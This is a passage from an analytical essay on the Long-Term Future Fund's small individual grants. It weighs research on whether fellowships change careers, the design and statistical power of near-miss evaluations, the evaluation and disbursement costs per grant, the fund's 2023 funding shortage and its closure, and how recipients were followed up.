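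The losers were also less likely to apply for a mid-career grant, and this wasn't because they had left academia or the country. About 25 percent of the losers who applied won one, compared with 44 percent of the winners who applied. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15 percent of them would have won instead of 10. By this estimate, their lower application rate explains about a third of the gap in mid-career grants. Using the winners' success rate instead would put the share nearer half.

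Postdoctoral fellowships from the NIH, the US funder of biomedical research, are closer in size to the LTFF's grants, at about $49,000 each in 2008. *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) estimated that a fellowship led to about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 20 percent. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2023) estimated that a fellowship raised the chance of winning any later NIH research award by 4.0 to 6.3 percentage points, and of winning a major independent award by 2.6 to 4.6 points.

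At those rates, the NIH paid for 22 to 38 fellowships for each additional scientist who won a major award, at a cost of roughly $1.1 million to $1.9 million. This overstates the cost of one career, because the NIH also got research from all the fellows. The figures are still a useful warning for grants to unproven people, because the NIH applicants already had doctorates and a mentor who had agreed to supervise them.

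NIH staff can depart from the order of the scores, so the funding cutoff isn't sharp. In *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, a working paper on the same programme, Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2018) found that about one decision in eight didn't follow the ranking. They therefore matched each fellow with an unsuccessful applicant who had a similar score and background. Matching can't correct for differences the records leave out, and its results depend on how it is done. The working paper put the effect on major awards at 4.6 to 6.1 points, well above the later published estimate.

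### Why the results point in different directions

Another team compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won the NIH's main research grant with 623 who narrowly missed it, all of whom applied between 1990 and 2005. Narrowly missing added about 12.6 percentage points to the chance of disappearing from the NIH system over the next ten years. But those who missed and stayed did better work by the usual measures. In the first five years, 16.1 percent of their papers were among the most cited 5 percent in their field, compared with 13.3 percent of the winners' papers.

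The researchers suspected that rejection had driven out the weaker scientists and left a stronger group behind. To check, they removed the narrow winners with the fewest highly cited papers until the dropout rates were equal, and the losers still did better. They concluded that an early setback seems to improve those who persevere.

*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a preprint that had not been revised after review, offers a simpler explanation. It covers 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Near the funding cutoff, losers who later reapplied did have higher citation rates than winners who reapplied. The difference vanished when the researchers followed everyone after the first application, including those who did not reapply. They suggest that losers tend to reapply only if their work is being well cited,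 while winners reapply regardless. In that case, removing the weakest winners doesn't make the groups comparable.

The Dutch study and the NIH study may reflect the same pattern, in which a grant keeps people in the competition and those who persist without one are unusually strong. A funder who judged its rejections by the applicants who stayed in touch would make the mistake of treating such a group as typical of everyone it rejected.

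The preprint also shows how simpler comparisons can mislead. Among all applicants, 26 percent of those who won early funding won later funding, compared with 15 percent of those who didn't. Among those near the funding line, the figures were 20 and 18 percent, and the preprint estimates the real effect at about 3 points, with some doubt about whether it was above zero. Most of the 11-point gap came from differences between the applicants. If the LTFF compared its recipients with everyone it had turned down, it could easily overstate its effect several times over.

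Some grants may have no effect. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that recipients of Russian grants in medicine had no more articles, citations or completed higher doctorates than rejected applicants. The paper pooled this result with studies from four other countries and found a small benefit, but attributed it to young scientists who already published a lot and were still maturing.

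The measured effect of a grant also depends on what rejected applicants do next. Jacob and Lefgren, in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, suggest that researchers who are denied an NIH grant may find money elsewhere, so the study may be comparing NIH-funded researchers with researchers funded by someone else. An unsuccessful fellowship applicant can often work on a mentor's grant. Software engineers who applied to the LTFF had no laboratory to fall back on if rejected, so a grant may have made more difference to them than to a scientist.

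Even with better data, near-miss comparisons could overstate the benefit of a grant, because they compare winning with being rejected, and a rejection can discourage someone who would otherwise have carried on. Without the LTFF, its unsuccessful applicants would not have faced that rejection, so part of any gap between the two groups might be harm to them rather than benefit to the winners. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which costs almost nothing.

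These comparisons also provide little evidence about the best recipients. An ML4Good organiser objected to the auditor's proposal for near-miss studies, arguing that the programme exists mostly for the top three people in a cohort of about 15, and that nobody like them ends up just below the cutoff. The auditor replied that the strongest applicants are the most likely to get into the field without help. Both could be right. People near the cutoff are the ones who matter to a funder choosing between 100 grants and 150, but a near-miss study would leave out much of the benefit a funder hopes for when deciding whether to make such grants at all.

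### The applications the LTFF put on hold

In mid-2023 the LTFF ran short of money and put on hold roughly the lowest-rated 40 percent of the applications above its funding bar. Comparing these applicants with funded ones might help show whether the grants made a difference. The fairest comparison would be with people who received similar scores in the preceding months, when the bar was the same and the fund could still afford to pay them.

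How useful this would be depends on how many of the held applicants the fund never paid. Asya Bergal expected to make several of the grants after a round of fundraising, but the fund hasn't published how many it made. About 20 grants a month had been clearing the bar, so the hold would have affected about 8 a month. If it lasted six months and the fund never paid any of them, that would be about 48 applicants, perhaps 24 of them individuals asking to study or do research.

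Groups of 24 are far too small to detect a moderate effect. Suppose half of the recipients were working in AI safety three years later, compared with 35 percent of similar people without grants. An evaluation would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. With 24 in each group, the gap would have to be about 40 points, such as 70 percent against 30 percent. Detecting a 5-point gap would take almost 1,600 people in each group, and the LTFF never made that many grants.

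An evaluator could add applicants who scored just below the bar at other times to the comparison group. With three comparison applicants for every recipient, about 110 recipients would be enough to detect a difference between 50 and 35 percent. The LTFF has made roughly 150 upskilling grants, so this is just possible for upskilling alone, but it would require more than 300 unsuccessful applicants who were nearly as good. Pooling the records of several funders would be more practical.

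Cut-off methods may also be a poor fit for the LTFF. Ginther and Heggeness warn that they don't suit many funding systems, because staff use discretion. At the LTFF, managers sometimes voted when they disagreed, and a grant's cost affected its score. If managers released the held applications they liked best, the applicants left unfunded would be weaker than the original group. An evaluator could avoid this by keeping everyone in the group the hold first put them in, even if they received money later.

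The effect would look smaller if some held applicants found money elsewhere. Suppose a grant adds 15 percentage points to a person's chance of working in the field, but a third of the held applicants got an equivalent grant from Coefficient Giving or another funder. The gap between the groups would shrink to 10 points, and an evaluator would need about 390 people in each group to detect it. A donor who wants to know what the LTFF added should use the 10 points, because other funders would have paid some of these people anyway, but someone who wants to know what a stipend does for a newcomer should use the 15.

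The delay itself might have affected some applicants. One person who had applied at the end of April 2023 wrote that they had emailed the fund twice over four months without a reply. Someone waiting that long might have taken an ordinary job in the meantime, and the comparison would then partly measure the effect of slow decisions.

Consent is another obstacle, because applicants submitted their details to ask for money, not to take part in a study. EA Funds, which presumably holds the records, would need to ask for their consent or document a legal basis for using the data, and hide their names from the analysts. Recipients who asked the fund for privacy may not want anyone to trace their careers. Outcomes are easier to collect, since public profiles often show whether someone works in AI safety. The person checking the profiles shouldn't know who received a grant, and the evaluators should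 define success before anyone sees the results.

A new funder could avoid much of this by asking for permission on its application form and choosing at random among close calls. Kidd doesn't randomise places at MATS because mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and because he thinks every cohort matters when powerful AI may be only a few years away. A solo stipend involves no mentor, and a funder that is nearly indifferent between two applicants loses very little by choosing between them at random.

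## What a small grant costs beyond the money paid out

The LTFF's managers justified Joshua Clymer's $1,500 grant partly by calling it cheap. But even when the payment is small, somebody has to read every application, including the ones that fail, and a charity has to check that it may lawfully pay each person. The recipient often gives up a higher income as well.

### Hours per application

In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch Zhang, 2023), a fund manager estimated that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff. If a full-time employee works 2,000 hours a year, that is 3,000 hours of staff time, or about 12 hours per grant.

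Those hours also had to cover the applications the fund rejected. If its capacity had stayed the same, the fund would have had about 7 hours per application in late 2021 (35 applications a month), 3.6 hours in 2022 (69 a month), and 2.8 hours in early 2023 (90 a month). Some of that time went to assigning applications and tracking deadlines. Hiring helped less than one might expect because Asya Bergal, the chair, had to spend more time on applications handled by newer evaluators. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, she writes that weaker hires mostly added to her work.

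Whether 2.8 hours is enough depends on the size of the grant. Suppose a careful look changes the decision on one application in ten, and each change saves half the value of the grant because the money goes to someone better. The careful look is then worth an average of $250 for a $5,000 request and $2,500 for a $50,000 request. The LTFF offered its managers $60 an hour, though many volunteered. Someone who could earn $400,000 a year elsewhere gives up about $200 an hour.

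| Request | Value of checking it | Hours justified at $60 an hour | At $100 an hour | At $200 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $250 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| $50,000 | $2,500 | 42 | 25 | 12.5 |

On these assumptions, 2.8 hours was about right for a $5,000 request and far too little for a $50,000 one. But a manager who works five hours a week for the fund would need five weeks to spend 25 hours on one applicant.

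Zhang argues in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (2022) that grant managers shouldn't spend long on most applications. The good and bad ones can be decided without much study, and most borderline ones are only slightly above or below the bar, so a wrong decision does little harm. If checking an application saves an average of 1% of the grant, it is worth $50 on a $5,000 request and $500 on a $50,000 one. At $100 an hour, that pays for half an hour and five hours of checking.

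A grantmaker can read an application in half an hour but won't learn much about a stranger in that time. One fund manager has written that applicants who belong to the community or have recognisable credentials often take much less work to evaluate than unknown applicants. A funder that tries to limit the time it spends on evaluation will therefore tend to fund people it has already heard of, even if anyone can apply.

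Other small-grant programmes have had the same difficulty. Astral Codex Ten's *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program* describes how the blogger who started its grants received 656 applications and was told to answer within a month or two. Working on nothing else for two months, he could have spent about half an hour on each. He had raised $1.5 million, which he reckoned could have saved 300 lives through a malaria charity, so he didn't feel free to guess which applications to fund.

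Applicants spend time too. Neill (2020) added up the costs that foundations impose on charities in *46% of grants cost more than they're worth*. Most of the grants he looked at took about two days to apply for, and the funders he cites received 5 to 7.4 applications per grant awarded, so charities did 10 to 15 days' work for each grant. The LTFF's form took much less work, and the fund received about 3.3 applications per grant. If each application took four hours, applicants together spent about 13 hours per grant, roughly as long as the managers did.

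### Paying the money out

After a fund manager recommended a grant, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity behind EA Funds, had to check that the grant fitted its charitable purposes and that it could make the payment, according to *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019). *Effective Altruism Funds Project Updates* estimated that this work cost very roughly $750 in staff time per grant when EA Funds was making about 120 grants a year.

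The cost was higher by 2023, when Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh wrote in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* that they wanted the LTFF's donors to cover about $400,000 a year of EA Funds' running costs. Spread over 250 grants, that is $1,600 each. Previously, 60 to 80 percent of the running costs went to disbursement, technology, legal work and similar services. The rest covered Parikh's salary, contractors, and the managers who accepted pay.

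A cost of $1,600 adds 3 percent to a $50,000 grant and 32 percent to a $5,000 one. According to *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime (LTFF and EAIF only)*, the fund considered requests as low as $1,000, so at the average cost it could spend more on making a grant than the recipient got. A $1,000 payment for a course is presumably simpler to make than the average grant, but nobody has published costs by grant size.

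Donors didn't see this expense because EA Funds raised its running costs separately and passed every dollar from the public to grantees. In 2023 it was considering a change under which 94 to 97 percent would go to grantees. Those percentages average large and small grants together, so they understate the overhead on a small stipend. A flat percentage fee has the same problem. Lightcone Commons normally takes 3 percent for its platform and 2 percent for its evaluators, which comes to $250 on a $5,000 grant, a third of what EA Funds once spent just to process a grant.

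### Why the LTFF closed

Parikh writes in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that most of the fund's grants were well within what the Centre for Effective Altruism could do, but a meaningful share of the ones he was most excited about were legally complex or risked the charity's reputation. His examples include grants to individuals, to for-profit companies, and for work close to policy and non-partisan advocacy. Many of these took disproportionate time, and he found himself choosing which grants to consider based on what the charity could easily handle. He thinks this is a reasonable tradeoff for the charity, but he didn't want to make it himself.

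The LTFF had always relied on fund managers who spent most of their week doing research or running organisations, because Parikh thinks full-time grantmakers lose touch with that work and struggle to develop deep views of their own. This may have improved the fund's judgement, but it also meant that time spent on a $10,000 application was time away from work the manager probably considered more important.

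Parikh speaks only for himself, and his account doesn't show that small stipends caused the fund to fail. Grants to companies and policy groups also caused trouble, and other funders had taken over some of the work. Some of the burden came from the host charity rather than the grants, and Parikh notes that EA Funds is working on ways to reduce the friction. Still, small stipends were supposed to take little work, and they were among the grants that wore out the people making them.

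The old managers keep control of the $2.8 million set aside for existing applicants and other projects, and they are spending part of it through the first round of Lightcone Commons. They didn't want to lower their bar much just to spend all the money. The $0.9 million seed grant lets the Transformative AI Fund start making grants before it has raised its own money. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* estimated that $1 million paid for roughly ten years of one person's work. At that rate, the $2.8 million would pay for about 28 years of work and the $0.9 million for about 9.

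Habryka runs Lightcone Commons and was also an LTFF manager, so Lightcone agreed to waive its fees on the LTFF's contribution. A reader replied that the fees concerned them less than the fact that, in such a small field, some of the money would probably go to the managers' friends and former colleagues. The reader thought this was inevitable, and acceptable as long as people recognised it.

The LTFF's replacement, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, has a narrower range. Its typical grants start at $10,000, which is more than many of the LTFF's smallest upskilling grants. Someone who needs $3,000 would do better to try BlueDot Impact's rapid grants. The new fund has a full-time head and is hiring a second grantmaker, which should make small applications less of a burden. But if two salaries and their overheads cost $300,000 a year, they would take up 30 percent of a $1 million budget and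 3 percent of a $10 million one, so the fund has to raise much more before staff costs are a small share of its budget.

Small donors are also losing a second option, Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund. Giving What We Can had relied on that fund and the LTFF to allocate its donors' money for reducing catastrophic risks, and both are closing.

### What recipients give up

A software engineer who earns $150,000 a year gives up $75,000 in salary to take a six-month grant. At the LTFF's usual 70 percent of industry pay, the fund pays $52,500. Habryka thought self-employed people need 20 to 40 percent more than a salary to be equally well paid, which would be $90,000 to $105,000 here. The recipient bears the difference of $37,500 to $52,500.

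For a recipient with a good job, lost income is by far the largest cost beyond the grant itself. A recent graduate with no job offer gives up much less.

The fund would have saved money by basing its rate on academic pay. When a reader asked why it didn't, since much of the work resembled academic research, one answer was that professors are compensated partly with prestige and tenure, which the fund couldn't offer. Deciding what to pay doctoral students was harder. In his question session, Zhang said that 70 percent of an industry salary would put them far out of line with their classmates, while a normal student stipend would leave them worse off than other grantees whose work was no more valuable. The managers never fully agreed on which principle should take priority.

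A six-month grant also gives little security. If the attempt fails, the recipient returns to the job market with a gap to explain. The gap matters less for an engineer who spent the time building things than for someone who left a career in another field to work on theory. The developer in Kagoshima gave up after four years of trying.

The fund let people return money if their plans changed, for instance because an employer hired them halfway through, so they didn't have to choose between a job and the project they had promised.

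### Slow answers and the 2023 shortage

Applicants were also worse off in 2023, when the LTFF ran short of money. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been major donors to the same causes, had collapsed in November 2022. Other organisations lost their funding, more people applied to the LTFF, and at least one of its managers was busy with the aftermath. At the start of July 2023 the fund had just under $1 million in reserve, about one month's spending at its recent rate.

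Some applicants didn't know the fund had put their requests on hold. One reader had just spoken to someone who suspected this had happened to them but had heard nothing. The applicant who had emailed the fund twice in four months got an apology and an explanation only after complaining in public. Zhang and Parikh asked donors for about $2.7 million for the LTFF over six months, with Open Philanthropy adding $2 for every $1 up to a limit. Two weeks later the fund had $3.3 million, counting the match, which was enough to spend about $550,000 a month, a little over half its target.

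Habryka said the applications waiting for money included many from people who had just finished MATS and wanted to continue their research. These applications were unusually good, and they were urgent because the participants had no income once the programme ended. Parikh guessed that $100 immediately was worth as much to the fund as $140 three months later. One donor found this hard to believe and suggested paying people half of their stipend at once and the rest when larger donations arrived. Daniel Eth, a guest manager, thought promises of later payment would cause many problems.

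The fund still said on its website that it would reply within eight weeks, and typically within four, when replies took about two months on average. One commenter called this a severe malfunction and doubted that the fund could become a real alternative to Open Philanthropy if it couldn't get the basics right. Zhang thought the criticism was fair. Parikh disagreed, because he had heard similar complaints about every other funder in the field. Another reader, who had raised money for ordinary charities, guessed that most foundations take three to six months.

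A charity can usually wait six months, since it has other donors and already pays its staff, but a person who needs the money for rent may have to take whatever job comes first. Bergal apologised to the applicants affected and changed the form to warn future applicants that the fund might miss their deadline and encourage them to apply elsewhere too.

Rejected applicants rarely got any advice. Zhang was sad about this, but he argued that usefully changing someone's plans takes careful attention and several calls, and that this seldom turns a rejected applicant into an outstanding one. He also worried that people might take a quick comment too seriously because it came from a funder. That reasoning is sound for the fund's managers, but a two-month wait followed by a rejection without feedback gives the applicant a poor basis for deciding whether to give up.

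### Incentives and follow-up

Habryka meant the 70 percent rule partly to deter people who expected to get away with little visible progress. After FTX collapsed, he considered cutting stipends substantially so that the money would last through future shocks, even if that meant losing talented people. He was very unsure about this.

Nobody has published evidence of how many recipients did little work. Low pay is a poor way to screen out people who want an easy year, because it also deters people with children or debts. Someone who plans to do very little may still find 70 percent of an industry salary attractive.

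Zhang and Parikh also warned that small grants to individuals subsidise a community of people who live from grant to grant, some of whom might do more good in technology, policy or academia. They added that a funder has less control over a recipient than an employer has over staff, so it is less able to stop someone from publishing dangerous information or harming the field's reputation. They called these problems structural and didn't expect to solve them.

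The fund could have done more to follow up on its grants. Bergal ended the requirement to report every grant publicly and replaced detailed reports with a database, because the managers were overwhelmed with applications. She saw this as giving up some public understanding to make more good grants, and in 2023 she still thought it was right. The change made it harder for outsiders to notice when a recipient had done nothing or had done very well.

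Modest stipends and short grants limit how much a funder can lose on one person, but both have costs. Giving two three-month grants instead of one six-month grant means evaluating and paying the person twice. If each round costs $1,600, the overhead on an average upskilling grant of $22,000 would rise from 7 to 15 percent. A funder could instead approve six months at once and release the second half after a short progress report, as several funders did with Josh Jacobson's grant. The manager then only has to check that the work is under way, instead of evaluating the person again from scratch.

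A final report needn't be long either. Neill estimated that reporting on a grant costs a small charity about a week's work, or £500, which is far too much for a $5,000 stipend. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested sending each recipient an automatic form that showed what they had promised and asked how it went, and having a person check a random sample of the answers. Another reader didn't trust people to grade themselves, but thought even a quick outside check of whether the project had happened would be useful. At $60 an hour, spending an hour on each of the 263 grants the LTFF made in the year to March 2023 would have cost less than $16,000, compared with the $9.1 million it awarded.
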